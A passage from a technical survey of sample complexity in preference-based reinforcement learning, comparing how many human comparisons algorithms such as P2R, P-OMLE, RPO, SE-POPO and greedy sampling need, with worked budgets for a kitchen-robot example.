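According to Chen and colleagues, the bound is only about H times a comparable bound for GOLF with per-step rewards. When coverability is low, seeing only the total reward therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. The method needs a stronger completeness assumption than GOLF because completeness has to hold for every candidate reward function. It also has to solve a nested optimisation problem, which is computationally difficult. Chen and colleagues say this drawback is common among algorithms for general function classes.

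Both difficulties shrink if the environment is deterministic. The reward of a step then equals the value of the move minus the value of the state it leads to. Adding up these differences over an episode gives the total reward, so a Q-function alone is enough to predict every outcome. Chen and colleagues use this in a simpler algorithm that needs no separate reward class or completeness assumption and runs only one episode per round.

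The main algorithm also extends to verdicts from the Bradley-Terry model. It pairs each exploratory episode with an episode of the reference policy and collects a verdict on which is better. It replaces the squared error in the outcomes with the logistic loss. It also subtracts an estimate of the reference policy's value from the promised value, because verdicts depend only on differences in total reward. The bound has the same order as before, apart from a constant that depends on β, the steepness of the link when total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

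This constant can be large because the proof contains the factor 4e^(2β)/β². The factor is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10, which corresponds to total rewards between 0 and 10 with the standard logistic curve. The factor reflects the same flatness of the link function that enters P2R's bound through α.

The extension also uses one comparison per pair of episodes, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In principle, P2R could avoid this by running the version for numerical outcomes as its subroutine. But Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only a reward class that slightly misses the true function, not arbitrary errors in the outcomes. Without a new robustness proof, P2R would have to use the coin-toss conversion, and its number of comparisons would then grow with the square of the number of episodes, which is worse than one comparison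 per pair.

### When only the total is visible

When coverability is high, learning from an episode's total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from the reward of each step. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem whose transitions are known. An algorithm that observes the reward of each step finds an ε-optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes, where d is now the number of features in the reward. An algorithm that observes only the total needs at least e^(cd) episodes, for some constant c > 0, to find a 0.1-optimal policy with probability 3/4.

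The construction starts from a large set of directions in d-dimensional space, written as vectors of length 1. One of them, v, is the secret target. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which is 1 if they are identical, and the set is spread out so that any two different directions have an overlap of at most 2/3. At the first step, the robot chooses a direction a from the set and moves to a state that records the choice. At the second step, its action makes no difference. Writing x for the overlap between a and v, the average rewards are

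step 1: (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3))/3

step 2: (1 − x)/3.

When we add them, the two x terms cancel. The total is 2/3 plus one third of max(0, x − 2/3), and the second term is zero unless the robot has chosen v itself.

| Overlap x of the choice with the target | Reward of step 1 | Reward of step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
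| 1 (the target itself) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With per-step feedback, the second reward reveals the overlap, up to noise. Each choice then gives one linear equation in the d unknown coordinates of v, so d linearly independent choices are enough to locate v. With only the total, all wrong choices look the same, even near misses, so the robot has to try the directions one by one.

The proof allows for 1.5^(d/2) directions. For d = 20, this is only about 57, which is less than d² = 400. For d = 100, it is about 640 million, far more than d² = 10,000. The separation therefore matters for rewards with many features and may not appear at all when there are few.

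Whole-episode verdicts don't help here either, for the same reason. Two wrong choices tie, so each wins half the time. Under the standard logistic link, the target beats a wrong choice only about 53% of the time, so the owner's verdicts don't show which direction to search in.

Chen and colleagues' positive result is consistent with this because the problem's coverability coefficient, C_cov, is very large. Each direction leads to its own state, which some policy reaches with probability 1. Any single distribution assigns probability at most 1/N to at least one of N such states, so C_cov is at least N.

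Several conditions rule out the problem. If the reward of each step is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights at every step, the total reward is the same weighted sum of the features added up over the episode. Each outcome is then a linear measurement of the weights, and anything that cancels in the total is also irrelevant to the choice of policy. The tabular setting is a special case. More generally, it is enough for the total reward, as a function of the whole trajectory, to have a low eluder dimension. Earlier work on learning from totals and from preferences relied on one of these two conditions. Low coverability also suffices, whatever form the reward takes.

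A simple reward for each step therefore doesn't guarantee that P2R needs only a few trajectories to be judged when the owner compares whole episodes. In the two-step problem, each step's reward has a low eluder dimension, but the totals form a class like the shelf with one favourite arrangement. P2R's bound on the number of trajectories to judge is then exponential in d, even before counting the episodes that the reward-based algorithm adds. If the owner compares single steps instead, the verdicts on second steps depend on the overlaps, and both P2R and the reward-based algorithm can find the target quickly.

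## How many human comparisons does the reduction need?

P2R adds no episodes, so its extra cost consists entirely of comparisons. Theorem 4 limits their number to the order of

d²/(α² g(ε)²).

One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories the owner may have to judge, and the other from the accuracy each label needs. Doubling the number of features in a linear reward therefore roughly quadruples the bound. The tolerance g(ε) shrinks as ε shrinks, and also as episodes get longer if the algorithm needs a reward at every step. The slope bound α is small if the owner is almost certain about some comparisons, or chooses almost at random in all of them.

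Wang and colleagues put the tolerances of their three example algorithms into the formula:

| Algorithm | Comparisons, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| GOLF | d_BE · d² · H²/(α²ε²) |
| OMLE | d_R · d²/(α²ε²) |

For linear rewards d_R is about as large as d, so OMLE's bound grows like d³. All three bounds quadruple when ε halves.

### A budget for a small kitchen

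Take a kitchen with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and a target of ε = 0.1. The owner compares single moves, which have rewards between 0 and 1, and the link is logistic. No gap exceeds 1, and the slope of the logistic curve at 1 is 0.197. (Wang and colleagues require the slope bound for gaps up to H even here. Using 0.197 relies on the inference that P2R can restrict its labels to gaps between −1 and 1, since the true gaps never leave that range.)

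Without constants and logarithms, the published bounds give

H³SA/ε² = 1,000 · 400/0.01 = 4 × 10⁷ episodes

H²S²A²/(α²ε²) = 100 · 160,000/(0.0387 · 0.01) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons.

That is about a thousand comparisons per episode. The ratio is SA/(α²H), which doesn't contain ε, so changing the target wouldn't change it. The number of comparisons in Theorem 4 doesn't depend on how many episodes the algorithm runs, but it can be far larger than the number of episodes.

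If the reward is linear in 10 features, the general formula with d = 10 and tolerance ε/H = 0.01 gives about 2.6 × 10⁷ comparisons. The next table compares these figures with those for two simpler methods. The last column assumes four seconds per comparison, as in the earlier estimates, and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Method | Moves to label | Comparisons per label | Total | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
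| Label every move of every episode | 4 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 57 million |
| P2R with a table of rewards | 400 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 23,000 |
| Label each state-action pair once and store the result | 400 | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 10⁸ | 57 |
| P2R with 10 features | 10 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 14 |

The third row, the brute-force layer with a cache, is an inference rather than a published result. When the reward is a table, the label of one state-action pair gives no information about any other pair, so each label only has to be accurate to within ε/H. P2R requires labels √d times as accurate, which multiplies the comparisons per label by d, or 400 here. For tables, one factor of d therefore comes from the general analysis rather than from the problem.

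A known lower bound for one-step problems supports this. Saha and Gopalan (2018) proved in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* that finding a near-optimal option among n takes at least on the order of n/ε² comparisons, where ε is measured in win probability. With H = 1 and n actions, P2R's bound grows like n², but labelling each action once gives a bound that grows like n.

For linear rewards, the second factor of d may be unavoidable. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) studied a learner that offers at most K options in each round and receives a ranking of them. They proved that the loss remaining after T rounds can be as large as order d/(K√T), where d is the number of features. For pairs, K is 2, so reducing the loss to ε takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds in the worst case.

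Keeping P2R's set of remaining reward functions gives a smaller bound on the number of comparisons than a cache alone only if the number of features, d, is below √N, where N is the number of different things to label. This is because the bound is proportional to d² with P2R and to N with a cache alone. With 400 state-action pairs, the limit is 20 features, and 10 features reduce the total by a factor of four. If people label whole evenings instead, nearly every evening may be new, so N can be as large as the number of episodes, and a cache alone saves almost nothing.

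### The constants

The proof of Theorem 4 sets the number of comparisons per queried trajectory at

m = 64 d ln(2/δ′)/(α²ε₀²), with ε₀ = g(ε)/2,

where δ′ is the probability that a single label is too inaccurate. For d = 10, a tolerance of g(ε) = 0.1, δ′ = 0.0005 and α = 0.197, this is about 5.5 × 10⁷ comparisons for each trajectory. One person would need 30 years to judge one evening. The formula without constants gives 26,000 comparisons for the same label, so the constants and the logarithm contribute a factor of about 2,100. At the budget's tolerance of 0.01, m would be another hundred times larger.

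Taking d = 10 is also generous. The explicit limit quoted earlier for the eluder dimension of ten linear features was about 338 at an accuracy of 0.1, and using that value for d would multiply the total by more than a thousand.

Much of the 64 is slack, and three small changes to the proof remove most of it (again an inference):

- Hoeffding's inequality is twice as strong as the form that the proof uses, which halves m.
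- The proof allows σ(r̂) to be twice as far from the true win probability as the observed share of wins is. Restricting the label to a range that contains the true gap can't move it further away, so this doubling is unnecessary, and m falls by a factor of 4.
- Each label needs to be accurate only to within ε₀/(2√d), not ε₀/(4√d), to keep the true reward in the set. This removes another factor of 4.

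Together they reduce 64 to 2, and m to about 1.7 million. That is still almost a year of work per trajectory.

### What a worst-case bound predicts

By Theorem 4, the total number of comparisons is at most d · m for every reward function in the class and every order of trajectories. The factor d is an upper limit on the number of trajectories that need judging, and a real run may need far fewer, as in the four-candidate example, where one judgement was enough. But P2R always makes exactly m comparisons on each trajectory it queries, even if fewer would have been enough. Choosing a smaller m reduces the number of comparisons per trajectory, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

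The bound doesn't predict how many comparisons a useful robot needs. OpenAI's simulated backflip took 900 bits of feedback, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also needed few comparisons in their experiments. Neither used P2R, so these results don't test its bound, but they show that learning from comparisons can take far fewer than 10¹⁰ of them. Theorem 4 has to hold even when the labeling errors form the most damaging pattern possible, which real errors are unlikely to do.

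Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank methods, since a better proof can shrink a bound while the algorithm stays the same. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives an example from one-step problems in which the learner is penalized for straying from a reference policy. An earlier analysis of greedy sampling had a regret bound proportional to an eluder dimension. The new proof replaces this dimension with a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound still contains e^(2η), where η sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. This exponential factor also appears when the learner sees numerical rewards, so it doesn't come from using comparisons.

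### The range of the rewards

When the owner compares whole evenings, the gap can be as large as H, and the logistic curve is almost flat there.

| Largest gap | Chance that the better one wins | α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5 × 10⁸ |

For large gaps, α is about e^(−H), so each extra step multiplies 1/α² by about 7.4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this exponential decrease in α can lead to large bounds on the number of comparisons.

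Measuring a large gap does take many comparisons, but fewer than Hoeffding's inequality suggests. At a gap of 10, the worse evening wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and only the frequency of these upsets distinguishes a gap of 10 from a gap of 9. Measuring the gap to within 0.1 takes roughly 100 upsets, so about 2.2 million comparisons. By this standard variance calculation, the number of comparisons needed per label grows like 1/α rather than 1/α². Hoeffding's inequality gives the square because it treats every verdict as being as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. A sharper inequality could therefore halve the exponent, but the number of comparisons would still grow exponentially with the gap for any method that measures large gaps directly.

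In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same growth in earlier bounds for training language models online. (R_max is the range of the rewards.) They argue that the algorithms, not just the proofs, are limited in this way, and that large ranges are common in practice because one answer is often clearly better than another, as when a question has a single correct solution. The bound in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) likewise grows polynomially with one constant that measures how hard it is to recover rewards from preferences, but only logarithmically with a second such constant.

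Comparing single moves avoids the exponential growth if each step's reward is at most 1, because the gap in reward between two moves then never exceeds 1, however long the episode is. Longer episodes still require more accurate labels, but this adds only a factor of H². Going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the per-step bound on comparisons by 4 if the numbers of states and actions stay the same. When whole evenings are compared, the same change multiplies 1/α² by about 5 × 10⁸.

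This advantage depends on both how decisive the owner is and the scale of the rewards. Suppose the owner prefers one move to another with probability σ(η · gap), where σ is the logistic function and η measures how decisive the owner is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the smallest slope of this curve is η · σ′(η), which gives the following results.

| Steepness η | How often the best move beats the worst | 1/α² |
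|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,600 |
| 1.54 | 82% | 20 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 million |

A comparison provides little information if the owner barely notices the difference between moves, or always chooses the same move from a given pair. The bound is smallest at a steepness of about 1.54, where the owner prefers the worst move to the best almost one time in five.

### Comparing with a weak baseline

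P2R takes its baseline τ₀ from an episode of random actions, which will usually be a bad evening. As the robot improves, its evenings move further above this baseline, into the flat part of the curve. Suppose the robot produces evenings worth 8 and 9. Against a baseline worth 0, they would lose about 3 and 1 of every 10,000 comparisons, and such similar rates are hard to tell apart. Against a baseline worth 7, they would lose about 2,700 and 1,200. For a given number of comparisons, the random baseline therefore makes the labels least reliable on the evenings that matter most for choosing the best policy.

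Chen, Chen and colleagues make this argument about language models, where many methods compare each new answer with one from the initial model. They tested this with an existing training method and a preference model as the judge. In one version both answers came from the current model, and in the other version one of them came from the initial model. After three rounds, the trained models beat the initial one 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, a small difference. Their average rewards differed much more. From the second round to the third, the average rose by about 3.3 when both answers came from the current model and by about 1.5 otherwise. (The paper's ablation table prints the two final averages the other way round. The discussion beside it, and a matching run reported elsewhere in the paper, indicate that somebody swapped them.)

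The proof of Theorem 4 doesn't require a random baseline, and any trajectory from a real episode would work. This suggests an easy improvement that Wang and colleagues don't propose. If a simple hand-written policy can produce an evening worth about 5, using that evening as τ₀ reduces the largest gap from 10 to 5, and 1/α² from 5 × 10⁸ to 23,000. The baseline still has to stay the same for the whole run. Chen, Chen and colleagues instead designed an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the comparison policy with a better one, and its bound grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards.

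### Ranking more than two at a time

The owner could also rank K trajectories at once. Wang and colleagues analyse this under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The owner picks a favourite from all K trajectories, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(η · r(τ)), then picks from the remaining trajectories in the same way until all are ranked. For three evenings with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and η = 1, the owner ranks the best first with probability 67%. The owner then ranks the second-best above the worst with probability 73%, so the whole ranking is correct 49% of the time.

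Saha and Gopalan describe an equivalent process in which each item receives a score plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the item with the highest total wins. Pairs within one ranking therefore give independent results if they have no items in common, because each item's noise is independent.

Wang and colleagues use this property to collect many verdicts on the same two evenings. The owner ranks K/2 copies of the new evening and K/2 copies of the baseline, and P2R matches each copy of one with a copy of the other before it looks at the result. A ranking of ten items thus provides five independent comparisons. Theorem 10 of their paper puts the number of rankings at the order of

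d²/(α² g(ε)² min{K, m}).

The minimum appears because one ranking is enough once it contains all m comparisons. With m in the millions, K is always smaller, so the saving is a factor of order K.

Wang and colleagues call it improbable that one person would rank copies of the same two items independently, and suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model. If the new evening is better than the baseline by 1 and η = 1, the Plackett-Luce model puts all five copies of the new evening above all five of the baseline only about 6% of the time. But a real owner who notices that the copies are identical will almost always keep them together. The ranking then contains only one judgement, and counting it as five would make P2R overconfident.

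Rankings of different items make more sense, and there the benefit depends on what the owner reports. Saha and Gopalan proved that naming only the winner among k options is no more informative, in the worst case, than comparing pairs. Showing more options provides more information, but the extra competition for first place cancels the gain. Ranking the top m options instead reduces the number of rounds by a factor of m. (This m is the length of the reported ranking, not P2R's number of repetitions.)

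An experiment in robot learning also supports this. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared learning from full rankings with learning from only the favourite option, on a driving task and a lunar lander, with 25 queries each. Learning from rankings was significantly faster, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing a favourite from five.

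Lee and colleagues proved in 2025 that the loss of their algorithm shrinks like d/√(KT) over T rounds when every set contains K options. Doubling the length of the rankings therefore halves the number of rounds needed for the same loss. They report that earlier guarantees for rankings stayed the same or even got worse as rankings grew longer. Wang and colleagues' 2023 theorem does improve with K, but only through the copies.

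P2R can't use rankings of different evenings without modification, because it requests judgements on one trajectory at a time and the reward-based algorithm waits for each label before it continues. Fewer rounds also wouldn't reduce the owner's work proportionally. Sorting ten different evenings takes at least 22 pairwise decisions in the worst case, so estimates of human time should count a ranking of ten as more than one question.

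### When the human cost stays small

For a reward with three features, gaps of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula without constants gives about 23,000 comparisons, or 26 hours of judging. Training would pause about three times for these comparisons, and a hundred people could finish each batch in a few minutes. But the guarantee would require roughly a thousand hours of judging, even with the tighter constants worked out above, so 26 hours is only what we might hope for in typical cases.

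The estimate of 26 hours rises to 2,600 with 30 features instead of three. With three features but gaps that reach 5, it rises to about 23,000 hours. To keep the gaps small, the owner has to compare single moves or use a baseline close to the evenings being judged. The estimate also requires a reward-based algorithm whose tolerance doesn't shrink as training gets longer. The coin-toss conversion doesn't meet this condition, so the judging would take 26 million hours for an algorithm that runs 10,000 episodes.

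## Do algorithms designed for preferences need fewer comparisons?

P2R needs accurate labels because it sits outside the learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm requests a reward, P2R has to return a single number, with no measure of its uncertainty. An algorithm designed for preferences can work with a set of possible reward functions and start acting before identifying the correct one. In 2023, Wang and colleagues attributed the large number of comparisons P2R needs to its black-box design and proposed a second algorithm, P-OMLE, that uses the comparison results directly.

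### P-OMLE

P-OMLE is a version of OMLE, which keeps every transition model and reward function that fits its data. When OMLE runs on P2R, it tests the reward functions against numerical labels. P-OMLE tests them against the owner's verdicts. It runs one episode to obtain a baseline τ₀ and then repeats four steps:

1. Among the remaining reward functions and transition models, find the combination that promises the largest expected gain over τ₀, together with the policy that achieves it.
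2. Run this policy for one episode and ask the owner to compare the result with τ₀ once.
3. Run one or more exploration policies to learn about the transitions.
4. Remove every reward function whose log-likelihood is more than a threshold below the highest one, and do the same for the transition models.

The log-likelihood of a reward function is the sum of ln p over all the verdicts so far, where p is the probability that the function and the link assign to each verdict. This sum pools the evidence from different evenings, so the algorithm doesn't need an accurate label for any single evening.

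In the four-candidate example, τ₁ wins 69% of its comparisons with the baseline under candidates A and B, and 55% under C and D. If A is true, each comparison lowers the log-likelihood of C and D by an average of 0.041 relative to A. The theorem's threshold for removing a candidate is a constant times ln(NT/δ), where N is the number of reward functions, T the number of rounds and δ the failure probability. With four candidates, 1,000 rounds, a failure probability of 5% and a constant of 1, the threshold is 11.3. About 275 comparisons would remove C and D, whereas P2R's settings required roughly 7,000.

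The general bounds are harder to compare. Here M is the number of transition models, d_P measures their complexity, and n is the number of exploration policies per round. The table omits constants and most logarithms.

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| P2R with OMLE | d_R · d²/(α²ε²) |
| P-OMLE | H² d_P n² ln M/ε² + H² d ln N/(α²ε²) |

Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear, since d_R and d both measure the complexity of the reward class. But P-OMLE's bound has two extra factors, H² and ln N. For a linear reward with d features, ln N is about d, because the number of distinguishable weight vectors grows exponentially with d. The reward term is then H²d²/(α²ε²), compared with d³/(α²ε²) for P2R. By this arithmetic, P-OMLE's bound can be smaller only if d exceeds H², which means more than 100 features when an episode has ten steps.

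P-OMLE also makes a comparison in every round, even when only the transitions are still uncertain. If the robot moves to a kitchen where d_P ln M is ten times as large, the first term grows tenfold although the owner's taste hasn't changed, while P2R's bound stays the same. P-OMLE could presumably skip a comparison whenever the remaining reward functions agree on the evening, as P2R does, but its theorem doesn't cover that variant.

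### Exploring with random rewards

Algorithms designed for preferences predate P2R. Xu and colleagues (2020) solved tabular problems with a dueling bandit algorithm, assuming structure in the preferences rather than an explicit link function. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) proved a regret bound of order d√T/α for tabular problems with a reward that is linear in trajectory features. Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues (2022) obtained a bound of order d√(HT) for problems with linear structure, avoiding α by assuming a linear preference model. Zhan and colleagues (2023) chose comparisons by experimental design, with a bound of order (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε². The last three methods require solving optimisation problems for which no efficient method is known, even in the tabular case. Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) gave the first algorithm with both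 sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial computing time, for problems with linear structure.

The optimisation is difficult because an optimistic algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value after adding a bonus for uncertainty. When the comparisons are between whole trajectories, this bonus depends on the policy's average features as a whole, so the algorithm can't work backwards one step at a time. Wu and Sun instead add random noise to the estimated reward and value functions, then compute the best policy for the noisy estimates in the usual way. The noise is larger where data are sparse, so an unfamiliar behaviour sometimes looks better than it is and the agent tries it.

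Wu and Sun's algorithm also tests whether each comparison is worth making. It generates one trajectory with the newest policy and one with the previous round's policy, then draws pairs of reward functions at random from around its current estimate. It requests a comparison only if the two functions in a pair differ, on average, by more than a threshold in the reward gap they assign to the trajectories. P2R's test uses the same idea but has to find the two remaining reward functions that differ most, whereas an average over random draws is easy to compute.

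Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extended randomised exploration in 2025 to any decision process that an existing reward-based algorithm can solve, provided the reward is linear in known features and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their basic method, RPO, repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the reward weights from all the verdicts so far by logistic regression.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that few comparisons have tested.
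3. Give the resulting reward function to the existing algorithm and obtain a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy, and ask for a verdict on the two trajectories.

After T rounds the regret is at most of order √(d³T/α), up to logarithmic factors. This improves the dependence on the number of features d from Wu and Sun's d³ to d^1.5. A second version explores without trying to perform well during training. It replaces the noisy estimate in step 2 with pure noise, and at the end computes a policy for the average of the estimated weights. The table gives the number of comparisons this version needs for an ε-optimal policy, next to the number Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give for P2R.

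| Method | Comparisons | Runs of the reward-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| P2R (2023) | d³/(α²ε²) | 1 |
| RPO, exploration version (2025) | d³/(αε²) | about one per comparison |

The improvement from 1/α² to 1/α matches the saving that the variance calculation for single labels suggested. For gaps of up to 10, it makes the bound about 22,000 times smaller.

P2R runs the existing algorithm once, but RPO starts a new learning problem in every round (last column). With ten features, gaps of up to 5 and ε = 1, RPO's formula gives about 150,000 rounds. A robot that had to learn from fresh experience in each round would need an enormous number of episodes. It could avoid most of them by exploring the kitchen thoroughly once and then using the same data to compute policies for any reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention such "reward-free" algorithms as a theoretically efficient option,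 but leave open whether they work in practice.

### Choosing which pairs to show

RPO still requests a verdict in every round. The improved version, LRPO-OD, first collects a batch of trajectory pairs and requests verdicts only when the batch could add enough information about the reward weights. It measures this information by the determinant of a matrix that records which feature differences the comparisons cover. If the determinant has to double before each batch of verdicts, LRPO-OD requests at most about 166 batches over 10,000 rounds with ten features, assuming trajectory feature vectors of length at most 10 and the paper's default settings.

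The algorithm repeatedly picks the pair in each batch that would increase the determinant most. It stops once the determinant is at least as large as it would be after comparing every pair once. Suppose a batch contains 100 pairs of evenings, of which 99 differ by one clean plate and one differs by one broken plate. If the matrix starts as the identity, comparing every pair once raises the determinant from 1 to 100 · 2 = 200. Making 14 comparisons about clean plates and 13 about the broken one raises it to 15 · 14 = 210. The algorithm therefore needs 27 comparisons instead of 100, because 99 comparisons about clean plates would mostly give the same information.

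The owner in this example has to judge the same broken plate 13 times, so the method, like P2R, has a problem when owners remember and repeat their answers.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe their method as the first in online preference-based reinforcement learning that lets people answer comparisons in parallel. P2R already allowed this in 2023, because its m comparisons for a trajectory don't depend on one another. LRPO-OD goes further by putting different pairs into one batch. Its regret bound is only a constant factor larger than RPO's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons in the worst case.

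In the paper's main experiment, a simulated cart has to balance a pole, and the task's built-in reward determines the verdict in each comparison. Over ten runs, RPO and its lazy versions performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. RPO used at most 150 comparisons, and LRPO-OD reached the highest performance with significantly fewer. The reward-trained agent received 4,915,200 reward values.

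Learning from preferences may still have taken more experience overall. The 4.9 million is the product of 24, 4,096 and 50, which are apparently the numbers of time steps, parallel simulations and policy updates. The preference-based agents made 30 updates in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total. If every update used the same amount of experience, they needed about 18 times as much as the agent with true rewards. P2R is designed to avoid this overhead. The task is also simple, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks and human evaluators would be a stronger test.

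### Replacing the comparison policy

The bounds so far still depend on α, so they grow exponentially with the range of the rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. The SE-POPO algorithm (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) avoids this exponential growth in a one-step setting, where a language model responds to a prompt and an evaluator compares the response with another response to the same prompt.

SE-POPO divides training into about R_max intervals, where R_max is the range of the rewards. Within each interval, the second response in every comparison comes from a fixed comparison policy. This policy is the initial model in the first interval and the policy that the previous interval produced in each later one, so it improves along with the model.

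Within an interval, the algorithm explores by favouring policies that might beat the comparison policy often, whereas earlier methods favoured policies that might earn a high reward. The two aims can differ widely, because a response that beats the comparison policy almost every time can still be far from the best one. Aiming for a high win rate keeps the search on differences that show up in the verdicts. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that if the penalty for moving away from the initial model is small enough, the total shortfall in win rate over T rounds grows like √(dT), with no exponential factor.

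A lemma turns this shortfall into a loss of reward. Let y\* be the best response to a prompt, y the current policy's response and y′ the comparison policy's. If r(y) is at most 1 above r(y′), then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

With rewards between 0 and 10, a response whose win rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the best response's is therefore at most 0.2 worse. The condition excludes comparison responses much weaker than y. The best response would win barely more often than y against those, as it would against P2R's random baseline. The best response y\* is never worse than the comparison response y′, so under the lemma's condition, the part of the logistic curve between the reward gaps y − y′ and y\* − y′ always reaches the steep section between 0 and 1.

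The comparison policy may start far below the best one, but then it is easy to improve on. If the initial response is worth 0 and the best one is worth 10, the best one wins nearly always, so a response whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of the best one's must win at least about 90% of the time. It is then worth at least about 2.2. Using it for comparison in the next interval leads to one worth at least about 4.4. The guaranteed steps shrink as the best response's lead over the comparison response narrows, but after four intervals the algorithm still reaches a response worth at least about 8.4. None of these steps requires anyone to distinguish two win rates that are both close to 100%. (This illustration has only one prompt and policies that always give the same response.)

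Altogether SE-POPO needs at most of order

d · R_max⁷ · ln N/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes.

R_max⁷ is still large: for R_max = 10 it is 10 million, which is less than the 500 million from a 1/α² bound but more than the 22,000 from a 1/α bound. Ignoring all other factors, R_max⁷ is smaller than 1/α only when the range exceeds about 22. The result shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons at moderate ranges.

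Chen, Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version by training a language model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with another model as the evaluator. They compared it with two existing methods. Iterative DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected responses without an exploration bonus, and XPO adds a bonus based on reward. The win rates are against a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a public benchmark that uses a different evaluator and corrects for answer length.

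| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, new kinds of prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 |

SE-POPO's lead over XPO in the first two columns is less than one percentage point, though the paper claims a "large margin", and the table doesn't show how much the results vary. The lead on AlpacaEval is larger, but the paper calls such benchmarks a poor guide because their evaluator differs from the one used in training. SE-POPO's answers were also slightly longer than those of iterative DPO. Since the experiment doesn't vary the range of the rewards, it can't confirm that the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with that range.

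### The 2023 conjecture about slopes

SE-POPO supports Wang and colleagues' conjecture that a local measure of the link function's slope could replace α, but only for one-step problems. It is also a different algorithm, not a better analysis of P2R. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave problems with several steps for future work.

Guarantees exist for preferences over several steps, but they keep the exponential factor. RPO's bound contains 1/α, and the bound for the outcome-based algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues grows exponentially with the steepness of the link. If the transitions are known and deterministic, a whole plan can be treated as a response and SE-POPO's argument should still apply, though this is an inference. The problem is harder when the robot still has to learn the kitchen's transitions.

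P2R could also use the moving baseline. All labels need the same offset, so after replacing τ₀, P2R would have to measure the gap between the old and new baselines and add it to later labels. By the earlier variance calculation, measuring a gap of 10 directly to within 0.1 takes about 2.2 million comparisons, while measuring it as five gaps of 2 takes about 24,000 in total. Splitting the gap requires the robot to have produced evenings of intermediate quality, and no published theorem covers the modification.

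### A penalty instead of exploration

Another way to save comparisons is to change the goal. In language-model training, developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from a reference policy, the model they started from. The objective is then

expected reward − (1/η) · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ and η sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that this objective needs neither optimism nor added noise. In each round, the greedy algorithm fits a reward function to the verdicts and computes the best policy for it as if the fit were exact. It then compares one response from this policy with one from the reference policy.

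The penalty makes this safe because it keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy therefore covers the responses that the optimal policy is likely to give. The regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and a fixed dataset of order 1/ε comparisons, rather than the usual 1/ε², is enough to learn an ε-optimal policy.

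The bound on the regret contains a factor of e^η. For a fixed dataset under the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem gives an explicit number:

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · ln(N/δ)/ε,

where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses and equals 1 when they match it exactly. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 180 million for η = 5.

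The faster rate also applies only to the penalised goal. Suppose the reference policy chooses among 100 responses with equal probability. Always giving the best one incurs a penalty of ln(100)/η. Reducing this penalty to 0.1 requires η to be about 46, which makes the factor e^η about 10²⁰. Greedy sampling is attractive when staying near the reference policy is part of the goal, but the theorem is of little use for a robot that starts with random actions and has to learn something completely different.

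In the paper's simulations, which used six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling and optimistic methods learned at very similar rates. The greedy method's total regret was slightly higher, which fits the larger constant in its bound.

### Lower bounds

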